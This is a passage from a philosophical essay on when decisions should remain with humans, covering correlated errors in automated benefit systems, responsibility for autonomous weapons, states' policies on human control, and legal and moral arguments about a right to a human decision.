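| Independent officials, each wrong 3% of the time | 30 | about 0.3% | practically zero |
| One system with a 2% chance of a total fault | 20 | 2% | 2% |
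| Ten independent systems, each with a 2% chance of a total fault and 100 claims to decide | 20 | about 18% | less than 0.1% |

Whether the single system is better depends on whether 1,000 errors at once are worse than 1,000 errors spread over many years. If each wrong refusal does the same harm regardless of what happens to other claimants, only the average matters and the single system is better. But if the appeals office can correct only 100 mistakes before claimants fall behind on their rent, it can almost always correct all the officials' errors, while a failure of the single system leaves 900 people waiting too long. Averaged over all batches, that is 18 people per batch, compared with fewer than two for ten systems.

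The officials' advantage depends on their independence, which real officials may lack. If the ministry sends all of them guidance that misstates the law, they may all refuse the same valid claims. Software from ten firms could also share a fault, perhaps because every firm used the same faulty data. But people may notice 1,000 wrong refusals from a shared fault sooner than 30 scattered ones, and can correct them all in the same way.

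None of this requires a person to judge each claim. The agency could run the single system on 50 claims, check the results thoroughly, and continue only if they were right. If the check always revealed the fault, the average number of errors would fall from 20 to one. Attributability would not help much either. A conscientious official who misread the law could get all 1,000 claims wrong while being answerable for every one. Correlated error is therefore a reason only for caution. An army that installs the same targeting software in all its drones faces a similar risk, and in a battle it may not be able to stop and check the results after the first 50 strikes.

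### Responsibility for deaths in war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that it relies on sensors and a target description that someone set in advance. Whoever activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

Robert Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons applies however rarely they make mistakes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an AI is in control.

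Sparrow considers the programmers first. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. It seems more reasonable to blame the commanding officer, but if the machine really chose its own target, she would be blamed for a choice she didn't make. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If they could, we would have to mourn them as we mourn soldiers, and sending them to war would no longer spare us those losses.

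Sparrow argues that respect for our enemies requires, at a minimum, that someone take responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. He also gives a practical reason, that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which no one is to blame, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

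His comparison with child soldiers shows that the problem is responsibility, not reliability. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. But the child cannot bear full responsibility for the killing, and the adults who gave the order do not fully control what the child does.

Sparrow gives a reason to want someone responsible that would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes, which the argument from stakes did not. However, he accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for the people it kills, including those it hits by accident. She judged that the attack was justified but did not choose each victim. His condition therefore doesn't require substantive human responsibility for every death, as long as someone is responsible for the attack.

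Much then depends on whether an autonomous weapon is more like artillery or more like a child soldier. Sparrow classed the weapons of 2007 with artillery, and a missile that attacks whatever matches the radar signature of a tank seems to belong with artillery too. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that when the kind of weapon most people have in mind commits a war crime, at least one human being is usually responsible. It also argues that although responsibility for some accidents is less clear, this is no reason to prefer guns and missiles. Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that commanders do have control over whether these weapons do harm.

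These replies seem right about any weapon that is merely unpredictable. Sparrow says real autonomy involves more, because the machine could choose a different target in some stronger sense, but he admits this "could" remains somewhat mysterious. Until someone explains it, we have little reason to think the commander's responsibility disappears.

Sparrow is more guarded in his later paper, *Robots and respect*. He thinks it unlikely that armies could ethically use autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in cities in the foreseeable future. But he provisionally concludes that none of the criticisms he has examined so far rules out limited uses against particular kinds of target. He then looks for a deeper explanation of why killer robots seem wrong.

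Some philosophers go further and think these weapons could make war more ethical. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) opposes a ban but does not claim that armies should use the weapons, all things considered. If a robot committed fewer war crimes than the soldiers it replaced, the argument from stakes would favour using the robot. Sparrow's demand for a responsible person would still stand, but its defenders would have to explain why it outweighs the lives that using the robot would save.

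### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens answered Sparrow by proposing a "blank check," in which a person agrees in advance to take the blame. Kiener objected that agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone deserve it.

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding version. They object that the blank check assigns responsibility by rank instead of by what people intended or did, which risks creating scapegoats. They think responsibility is meaningful only if the person intended the effect, caused it, understood what it would involve and had a choice. The person must also be able to accept praise or blame as a judgement of their own character. Nobody can meet these conditions for an outcome that no one could foresee.

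People can take a "moral gambit" by choosing to build or use a weapon that they know may behave in ways nobody predicted, hoping that nothing goes wrong, and accepting responsibility if it does. An army cannot order anyone to do this or make it part of a job. It also has to ensure that volunteers understand the technology and the place where they will use it.

Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit for non-lethal weapons, such as those that disable equipment, if the army has made accidental deaths as unlikely as it can. They reject it for lethal weapons, because the volunteer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and out of military necessity.

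Kiener's objection is weaker against the gambit than against the blank check, because someone who knowingly takes a serious risk with a weapon may well deserve blame for it. But her knowledge and choice then justify the blame, and her formal acceptance of responsibility adds little.

The ban on lethal gambits is harder to defend. An artillery officer also gambles with other people's lives, and the law of war permits this if she aims at a military target and does not expect excessive harm to civilians. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that gunners know roughly how far a shell will stray. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet that has a predictable path, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

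Better testing could reduce that difference, as could limits on where a weapon can fly or how large a warhead it carries. If unpredictability is the only objection to lethal autonomous weapons, it justifies caution only until they become predictable enough. A permanent ban would need another reason why a machine should not select a person to kill.

### What states say about lethal force and nuclear weapons

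Governments tend to express both concerns at once. In 2019 the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons said that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people directly. The first ban is a precaution. The second would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person, so it must have another basis, perhaps the kind of respect that Sparrow describes.

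The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander who decides that an area contains only enemy tanks, and releases a weapon to find and attack them, might well have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. Like an artillery officer, she would be answerable for the attack without having judged each target.

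Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces choose targets, without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, the guidance describes an expected shift from the current practice of humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. According to the guidance, the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is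 always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the guidance, which describes full autonomy as a future possibility.

Sparrow predicted this pressure in 2007. He thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but that combat would eventually leave people too little time to decide. Enemies would also attack the communication links that human approval depends on. Once one country had weapons that worked without approval, the others would have a strong incentive to follow. If he is right, an army's commitment to human judgement may last only as long as its rivals keep a similar commitment, which is an argument for an international agreement.

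States have not agreed on international rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for five days. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on such rules. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

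Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS also reported that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. States therefore disagree more about whether a treaty should compel them to ensure some human control than about whether people should keep it. The laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, already apply to autonomous weapons.

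The two largest military spenders have gone further in their statements on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. This was a political statement, with no means of checking that either side complies.

The case for caution is strongest for nuclear launch decisions. A launch could kill millions of people, nobody could reverse it or compensate for it, and a single false alarm could set off the whole exchange. No test can show how software would perform in a real nuclear crisis. These reasons would support human control even if nobody cared about blame. Sparrow's reason, that someone should be answerable for a decision to kill on that scale, also supports it.

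The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, but a leader may depend on software well before then. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks each nearby aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a computer's warning of incoming missiles would be in much the same position.

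## Decisions that determine a person's rights

A wrongly refused disability benefit does far less damage than a nuclear launch, and the agency can usually correct the mistake. If a person should still decide the claim, it may be because the decision settles what the claimant is entitled to. Many people think a government owes someone a decision by a human being before it takes away their liberty or denies them an income the law promises. Lawyers call this a right to a human decision.

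### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of automated decisions, distinguishes three proposals. A right to contest would let the claimant take the software's refusal to an official who could change it. A right to opt out would let her ask in advance for an official to decide instead. An exclusion would forbid the agency to let software decide such claims, even if claimants wanted it to. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany finds versions of a right to a human decision in European, American, Chinese and African law. He expects it to become a recognised human right, although the laws differ on which decisions it covers and how much the human has to do.

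These proposals protect different people. A right to contest helps only claimants who suspect a mistake and have the energy to object, and an opt-out helps only those who know beforehand that software might handle their case badly. An exclusion protects people who would neither object nor opt out, but it also overrides claimants who would prefer the software. An argument for one proposal may therefore not support the others. A chance to contest may be enough if the worry is that the software lacks a fact only the claimant knows. But if the worry is that machines should not condemn people at all, an appeal comes too late, because the machine has already condemned the person.

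All three also need a line between human and machine decisions, and decisions that combine the two are likely to blur it. An official might read a summary that software wrote and then accept the outcome it recommends. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), points out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the type of model, the data it learns from and the goal it pursues. He thinks a right to a human decision makes sense only as a demand that someone get involved after the software has classified a particular individual.

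### Huq's case against a general right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers government decisions that give people benefits or coerce them, and that are made often enough for past data to support good predictions. He examines four possible justifications for a right to have a human make these decisions, and thinks none of them works in general.

Accuracy is the simplest consideration. American courts mostly ask whether a procedure keeps the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, and they don't guarantee each person a correct decision. By that standard, software will often do better than officials. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that relying on a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released people who reoffend from 20% to 10%, though he notes that some researchers doubt anyone can predict violence by individuals. He regards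 errors that fall mainly on a racial minority as a serious problem of equality. Returning the decisions to less accurate officials could leave the same racial disparity and produce more errors.

The next justification is that people may want to take part in a decision even if doing so makes no difference to the result. Huq replies that being ranked in a hurry by a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that people who face stigma for claiming welfare may find an impersonal system kinder. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese's favourable review of the article in The Regulatory Review, mentions eBay's fully automated system for settling disputes. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never had a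 dispute.

However, a dispute over a parcel is weak evidence about decisions to send someone to prison. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. A preference can also matter even if it depends on custom. Burial customs vary widely, for example, but a hospital would still wrong a family by ignoring theirs.

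Taking part can also change the outcome, because people know things about themselves that no database contains. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. Nobody caught the error until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq thinks her story is a misleading argument for a right to such an official, because it leaves out everyone else who would use that right. Officials who can overrule software also overrule it when it is correct, and in studies of probation officers this made predictions of reoffending less accurate overall. Whether people appeal also depends on their money and education, not only on the strength of their case.

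Suppose the software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50 claimants, 25 appeal, and an official grants 20 of the appeals. Another 200 people appeal against correct refusals, and the official wrongly grants 30 of those appeals. The system now makes 60 mistakes instead of 50, which is the kind of result Huq has in mind. But wrongful refusals have fallen from 50 to 30, and the other 30 mistakes are wrongful payments. If refusing a disabled person an income is more than one and a half times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, the appeals have done more good than harm, leaving aside the official's time. Huq rightly says that wrongful payments have victims too, since the money could have gone to someone in need, and that a mistaken release on bail can lead to a violent crime. Whether the right to contest is worthwhile therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is,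 not only on the total number of errors.

Huq's better argument is that an appeal is pointless if a fixed rule has already decided which facts count and the software has those facts right. If a pension starts at 67, software that refuses it to a woman of 64 has determined her legal rights, but nobody needs to weigh her case because only her date of birth matters. So a decision can settle someone's rights without requiring a human. Disability is different because people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Huq thinks that even a loose standard may turn into predictable rules after thousands of cases, but those rules will be least suited to unusual claimants, who have the most to gain from a hearing.

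Huq adds that if the software lacks an important fact, the agency should improve the data for everyone instead of correcting one claim at a time. That is sensible, but the agency has to learn what is missing. Appeals are one way to find out, and he accepts that they may help to diagnose faults.

### Reasons, statistics and social power

A third justification is that a government shouldn't use its power on a hunch and should treat people as individuals.

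Huq answers that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also says that software has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose its purpose and data. Neither answer helps the benefit claimant much. When the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has normally considered it already, and that court's decision stands. The designers' reasons, like the head of department's reasons for buying the software, don't explain why this woman's claim failed.

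Huq is more convincing on individual treatment. Software can consider as much information about a person as an official can, and officials generalise too. But he accepts an important distinction between inferring something from the odds and observing it, which he illustrates with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen is in a better position, because she would normally have noticed if it had been another colour, whereas the owner would have made the same bet either way.

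Suppose a court convicted a man because 90% of people like him were guilty. It would have convicted him whether or not he committed the crime, so the law would give him no reason not to commit it. Huq concludes that statistics about groups can support predictions but are less suitable for holding people responsible for what they have done. He doesn't think this justifies a general right, because deterrence is the government's interest, not the individual's, and because governments mostly use machine learning to predict. The first reason seems wrong, because an innocent man has a strong interest of his own in not being blamed on evidence that would have been the same whatever he did. Huq does accept that machines may be unsuitable for decisions whose main purpose is to allocate blame.

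The last justification concerns wider social harms rather than harms to the individual. Involving people makes power slower and more expensive to use, which might be desirable for a fleet of lethal drones, for example. Officials who handle new cases can keep the law open to revision. Machine learning may also favour governments and large companies, which have the most data, over everybody else. Huq shares this last concern but doubts that individuals could shift the balance of power by separately asking for a human official. He compares this to online privacy, where people who control their own data often give it away for very little. He would rather use audits or break up concentrations of power directly.

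This is a good argument against relying on rights to contest or opt out, which have no effect unless someone uses them. It doesn't apply to an exclusion, which limits the government even if no claimant complains.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq would rule out machine decisions where there is too little data, where nobody can define or measure what the machine should predict, and where the decision has an ethical element. But he bases these limits on what machines can do, so the ethical limit would lapse if machines became good enough at ethics. Writing in 2020, he did not expect that in the foreseeable future.

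Where machines are suitable, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed data and must meet the normal standards of the industry. It should also comply with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details to later work. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to reoffend.

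The benefits agency, for example, might check that medical records are correct and up to date, compare a sample of refusals with careful assessments by specialists, and test whether the software wrongly refuses some groups more often than others. It would have to repeat these checks while the software was in use. The checks would probably help far more people than appeals do, including many who would never think of appealing.

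Software tests would do little for someone like Taylor if the system that failed her generally worked well. Huq says that a mistake does not by itself show that anyone has been wronged, since even the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some innocent people to be convicted. But courts that accept this risk still hear appeals. Accepting that a system will make some mistakes nobody knows about does not justify giving people no way to point out the ones they have found. An agency can both test its software and hear appeals.

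### Susienka on bearing the moral weight

Suppose the software never made a mistake. Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something would still be lost if it made life-changing decisions, even if it always agreed with human experts. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some such cases, and that public debate should settle which. (She lists Huq among the right's advocates, although he argues against it.)

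Susienka's main premise concerns recognition respect, an idea she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. This is the respect we owe someone simply for being a person, unlike the esteem people earn by being good at something. We show it by taking proper account of the fact that they are a person when we decide how to treat them. Susienka thinks that when a decision will change someone's life, respecting them requires another person to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the judgement as their own and apply it to the individual, knowing how it will affect him or her. An official who merely reports the software's result hasn't done this. In her view the software can't do it either, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

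She adds that doctors' roles already give them duties to their particular patients, as judges' roles do to the defendants in front of them, so when software takes over, an identifiable person stops doing something they owed to someone. She distinguishes this failure from a responsibility gap because it remains even when the decision is correct, so her account fits the case of the benefit claimant well.

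Her third premise is about the people who hand decisions over. She follows the philosopher John Dewey in thinking that people flourish partly by taking real responsibility for their society, and fears that they will lose the ability to do so if they stop practising. She also borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's point that asking what the law requires always includes asking whether we should obey it. A judge who has to impose a harsh mandatory sentence on a particular person may begin to doubt the law, whereas software would just apply it.

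### Testing her premises

Susienka's argument has difficulty with a bored official who refuses a claim without reading it, because a human has made the decision without respecting the claimant. She could reply that the official has at least failed in a duty, so the claimant can complain about him, whereas software has no duties. But a right that mostly produced officials like him would be worth very little. Her premise supports a right to have someone weigh the case, which is more demanding and more expensive than a right to have a human decide it.

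Susienka writes that deciding another person's future "ought not leave us cold". This seems to require more than recognition respect does. An official at the end of a long day can give every fact about a claimant its proper weight without being moved by them, and it would be odd to say that she had failed to treat the claimant as a person.

An institution can also show respect by making better decisions. If officials wrongly refuse three valid claims in a hundred and software only two, the extra person whom the officials refuse could reasonably doubt that their respect has benefited her. Susienka replies that treating everyone the same isn't the same as recognising each of them, and she is probably right. A hospital that cured its patients without anyone speaking to them would respect something important about them, but not everything. Still, she accepts that using AI may sometimes be the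 best option overall, and that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer it. She has identified a real loss, which an institution needs a good reason to impose, but it normally takes more than a good reason to outweigh a right.

She weakens her case by claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual from probabilities. A doctor who knows that 90% of patients with a certain scan result have cancer knows something important about the next patient with that result. The example of Huq's laptop provides a better reason to distrust statistics, but mainly when assigning blame.

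The premise about roles is stronger for judges than for benefits officials. A duty to look after someone doesn't always require deciding personally. For example, a doctor may serve her patients best by relying on a test she couldn't carry out herself. Roles can also change, and if the agency abolished its caseworkers, no official would have a personal duty to the claimant. Susienka thinks that replacing people in this way demeans the role and flattens the relationship, but that objection depends on why the role should exist, which its current duties don't explain.

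Officials probably gain little dignity from routine paperwork, and software that handled the easy claims might leave them more time to exercise judgement on the difficult ones. A claimant also can't insist that an official decide her case for the official's own good. The risk that people will forget how to judge is a reason to keep some of them practising, but preserving that skill is a social benefit like those Huq discusses, and it doesn't give any individual a right to a human decision.

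### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be vulnerable to judgement. A juror who convicts a stranger of fraud could one day face a jury herself. This should make her think that she might have been in his place, and it makes judging people a form of self-government. Software never stands trial, so they say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their argument would hold even if machines produced better results than people by every measure.

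Judges are not equally exposed to the law. A wealthy judge is unlikely to be prosecuted for sleeping in a doorway. Jurors drawn from every part of society come closer to the ideal of equal exposure, and so does a benefits official, who could become disabled tomorrow and have to apply for the same benefits.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that exchanging roles matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. One plausible aim is restraint, since people who might face a punishment themselves have a reason not to make it too cruel. The citizens who set limits on an AI judge's sentences would have that reason too, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi would be right if restraint were the only aim.

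In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that being able to imagine oneself in the other's place makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for a right because it is a gift to which nobody is entitled. However, a defendant could be entitled to a judge who is capable of mercy without being entitled to mercy itself. Similarly, defendants may have a right to a jury that is free to acquit them, even though nobody has a right to an acquittal.

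### The non-delegable core

Respect and mercy depend on what goes on in the decision-maker's mind. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues instead from political legitimacy that software should never make certain government decisions, which it calls the "non-delegable core". A decision belongs to this core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires a moral judgement about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

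The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should not make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That kind of argument gets weaker if machines improve. Engin and colleagues take no position on how good machines' decisions are or might become. They think a government's authority has to run in an unbroken chain from the public to a human being whom others can punish or remove, so the chain cannot end in software. Using a second AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because the chain still doesn't reach a human. They also expect better software to make the problem worse, because people are less willing to question a system that is usually right.

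They want a person to take part in making the decision, and say that reviewing the result afterwards is not enough. A right to contest would therefore not satisfy them. For decisions in the core, they need a rule that excludes decisions made without a person.

One objection is that humans wrote the rules, so the software's decisions are human decisions. Huq says something similar about the reasons that designers build in. Engin and colleagues answer that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. If a case depends on something the rule-makers never thought of, they can't have decided it. This seems right about a disability that the form doesn't cover. It fails for the pension at 67, which the rule-makers did decide, and for other decisions that meet one of the criteria but require no judgment. For example, a speeding fine is an exercise of coercive power,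 but few drivers feel that it is illegitimate because it was set by a camera and a printed tariff.

It is also unclear why legitimacy should require someone to be present. Engin and colleagues describe how, in older governments, a minister took responsibility for every decision made under her authority, and parliament could remove her. She never saw most of those decisions. A minister could take responsibility for software in the same way, and responsibility would still rest with a person. Engin and colleagues might reply that in the past a civil servant further down had always judged the case. But the civil servant was usually anonymous, and the minister answered to parliament. The civil servant added judgement, and if that is what we would miss, the question is again how well software judges, or, as Susienka asks, whether anyone considered the claimant.

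Their argument is stronger as a case for making someone accountable for the system. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. They also say that some harms appear only across many decisions, as when the moderation of millions of online posts gradually narrows public debate. For those harms they propose constant monitoring and correction instead of a person in each decision, which is close to Huq's proposal.

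### Whether the right has worked

European law has included a right to a human decision for decades, but in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl concludes that it has achieved none of the goals used to justify it, from accuracy to dignity. He would replace the general protection of human decisions with efforts to foster human agency, by involving people "before, after, and above the loop". In the benefits agency, this might mean that claimants and doctors help decide what the software should assess, officials hear challenges to its decisions, and someone has the power to suspend it.

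This doesn't refute Susienka's moral claim, because a legal right can fail through its exceptions or a lack of enforcement. But she wants the right because of what it would do for people, and a right that leaves them no better respected doesn't serve that purpose. The proposal is also more about the claimant's agency, which an automated system can support, than about the official's.

### The benefit refusal and the prison sentence

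The case for a right to contest a disability refusal is strong. How far a bad back prevents someone from working is partly a matter of judgement, the claimant knows things about it that her records don't show, and a wrongful refusal is probably worse than a wrongful payment. The official should consider the claim afresh, without requiring the claimant to prove a mistake first, since she may have no way of finding one. An opt-out would also help people with conditions so rare that the software was trained on few similar cases.

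Excluding software from the decision is much harder to justify here, because that would slow down every claim, including the many that the software would correctly grant. A claimant who is correctly refused and never appeals does still lack something, as Susienka would say, because nobody has considered her. But the agency has offered to consider her, and respect doesn't seem to require the agency to insist on it.

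The arguments for excluding machines from the decision are more convincing for a prison sentence. The court coerces and blames the defendant, the judge already has a duty to him, and he may hope for mercy. Huq also would not give machines decisions with an ethical element. He does think software can help predict whether someone will reoffend. A judge could consult such a prediction, but she would still have to decide what punishment the defendant deserves.

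It is less clear whether a defendant should be able to choose a machine anyway. Someone from a minority that the courts have long treated harshly might have good reason to, and Susienka doesn't want to rule this out. If the right exists only for the defendant's sake, he should presumably be able to give it up. But if the public may condemn people only through someone who is accountable to it and subject to the same laws, the choice isn't his alone, just as he couldn't agree to let a private company try him. Defendants in many countries can give up their right to a jury, but a judge still has to pass the sentence.

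## Decisions that call for moral judgement

Almost every decision has an ethical element. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, points out that software for diagnosing disease has to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms, which is partly an ethical matter. A spam filter involves a smaller trade-off of the same kind. Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, but if any such element were enough to require a person, people would have to decide almost everything, so this criterion needs to be narrower.

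### Setting a standard and applying one

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) separates original decisions from derivative ones. An original decision takes independent and often creative thought, as when a sport's governing body writes the rules of the game. A derivative decision implements an earlier one, as when a referee applies those rules. She counts making laws and setting a university's admissions criteria as original decisions, and judging court cases and selecting applicants as derivative ones. She accepts that the line is blurry and that many decisions mix the two.

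The distinction matters to Alrawashdeh because it affects who is responsible. In her example, a woman in her early twenties comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The nurse sorts patients by urgency under the hospital's guidelines, which treat young women as unlikely to have heart problems. He places her low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh thinks no one may be responsible, since even perfect guidelines would leave some patients waiting too long. But if the guidelines were flawed, she holds the people who wrote them responsible and not the nurse, who would have broken his professional duties by ignoring the guidelines.

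In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is a kind of calculation that a programmer could in principle write down, while choosing takes judgement. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, a question that appalled Weizenbaum. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but objected that it would always do so on a basis that no human being should accept.

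The two distinctions classify sentencing differently. A judge who picks four years from a range of two to ten is implementing a statute, so Alrawashdeh would call her decision derivative, but Weizenbaum would surely call it a choice. Weizenbaum's distinction fits better here. How much moral judgement a decision needs depends more on how much the rule leaves open than on whether someone else wrote the rule. A pension age of 67 leaves nothing open, "unable to work" leaves a fair amount, and a wide sentencing range leaves a great deal.

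### The argument from moral agency

Alrawashdeh's case against letting computers make original decisions has roughly these steps:

1. Responsibility for a derivative decision often goes back to whoever made the original decision, but responsibility for an original decision stops with its maker.
2. Only a moral agent can be responsible.
3. Computers are not moral agents.
4. So if a computer makes an original decision, nobody is responsible for it.
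5. Having someone responsible is worth more than the speed or accuracy that a computer would add.
6. So only moral agents should make original decisions.

The second step relies on P. F. Strawson, who tied responsibility to attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. We can sensibly resent a person who punches us, but not a cat that bites. For the third step, Alrawashdeh argues that moral agency requires a grasp of moral reasons, and that a computer can't fully grasp what is wrong with torture if it has never felt pain. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, denies that moral agency requires consciousness, but also concludes that existing systems are not moral agents. She argues that they lack moral understanding and that, having no mental states, they cannot act intentionally. The two would disagree only about a future machine that understood moral reasons without feeling anything.

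The first step is weaker, because people who let a computer make an original decision have decided something themselves. Suppose a hospital asks a language model to draft its triage guidelines. If a committee argues over the draft, amends it and adopts it, the committee has made the original decision, just as legislators do when they pass a bill that a clerk drafted. If the members adopt it unread, they are only nominally involved. We can blame them for that, but nobody has judged that young women with chest pain can safely wait. Alrawashdeh herself concludes that computers may decide if the decision traces back to a person willing to take responsibility. Her argument therefore supports requiring someone to weigh a standard before adopting it, but doesn't rule out a computer proposing one.

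The fifth step needs more support than she gives it. She says victims can find it empowering to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me", and that nobody can say this to a computer. But by her own account, the young woman might have nobody to say it to even in a hospital run entirely by people. Most patients would also give up the chance to blame someone for a noticeably lower risk of having a heart attack in the waiting room. The step is more plausible for sentencing, where assigning blame is part of the court's job.

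### A cruel result that nobody foresaw

Suppose a benefits department stops paying anyone who spends more than 28 days abroad, so that people who have emigrated can't keep claiming. The rule has exceptions for medical treatment and funerals. A disabled man flies out to sit with his dying mother, and in his fourth week there a volcanic eruption grounds all flights. He gets home on day 35. The department's software has applied the rule correctly and stopped his payments. Because a new claim takes three months, he loses his flat.

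The software made a derivative decision and applied the rule perfectly, so on Alrawashdeh's account we have to look to the people who wrote the rule for the judgement behind it. They decided that emigrants should lose the benefit, but they never decided that a stranded man should lose his home, and the idea might have horrified them. His treatment therefore does not express their judgement in the way that the treatment of emigrants does.

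The people who wrote the rule are still responsible for giving nobody the power to set it aside. The philosopher John McDowell, quoted in Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), argued that however subtly someone codifies morality, there will inevitably be cases where applying the rules mechanically seems wrong. Anyone who writes a rule for thousands of people can know this. The rule's writers could not have foreseen the eruption, but they could foresee that something would go wrong for someone. Their failure to allow for that was serious, and it would have been serious even if, by luck, no hard case had ever come up.

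Sparrow goes further about software. He thinks its designers or users, or both, become responsible for whatever it does, even in situations they could not anticipate. This is in tension with his argument in *Killer Robots* that it would be unfair to blame a commander for an autonomous weapon's own choice of target. Perhaps he would say that he was then imagining machines with real autonomy, and that he now thinks machines cannot make ethical choices at all. Even so, being responsible for taking a risk is different from having chosen the result. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) recognise the danger of holding people responsible for things they had no control over.

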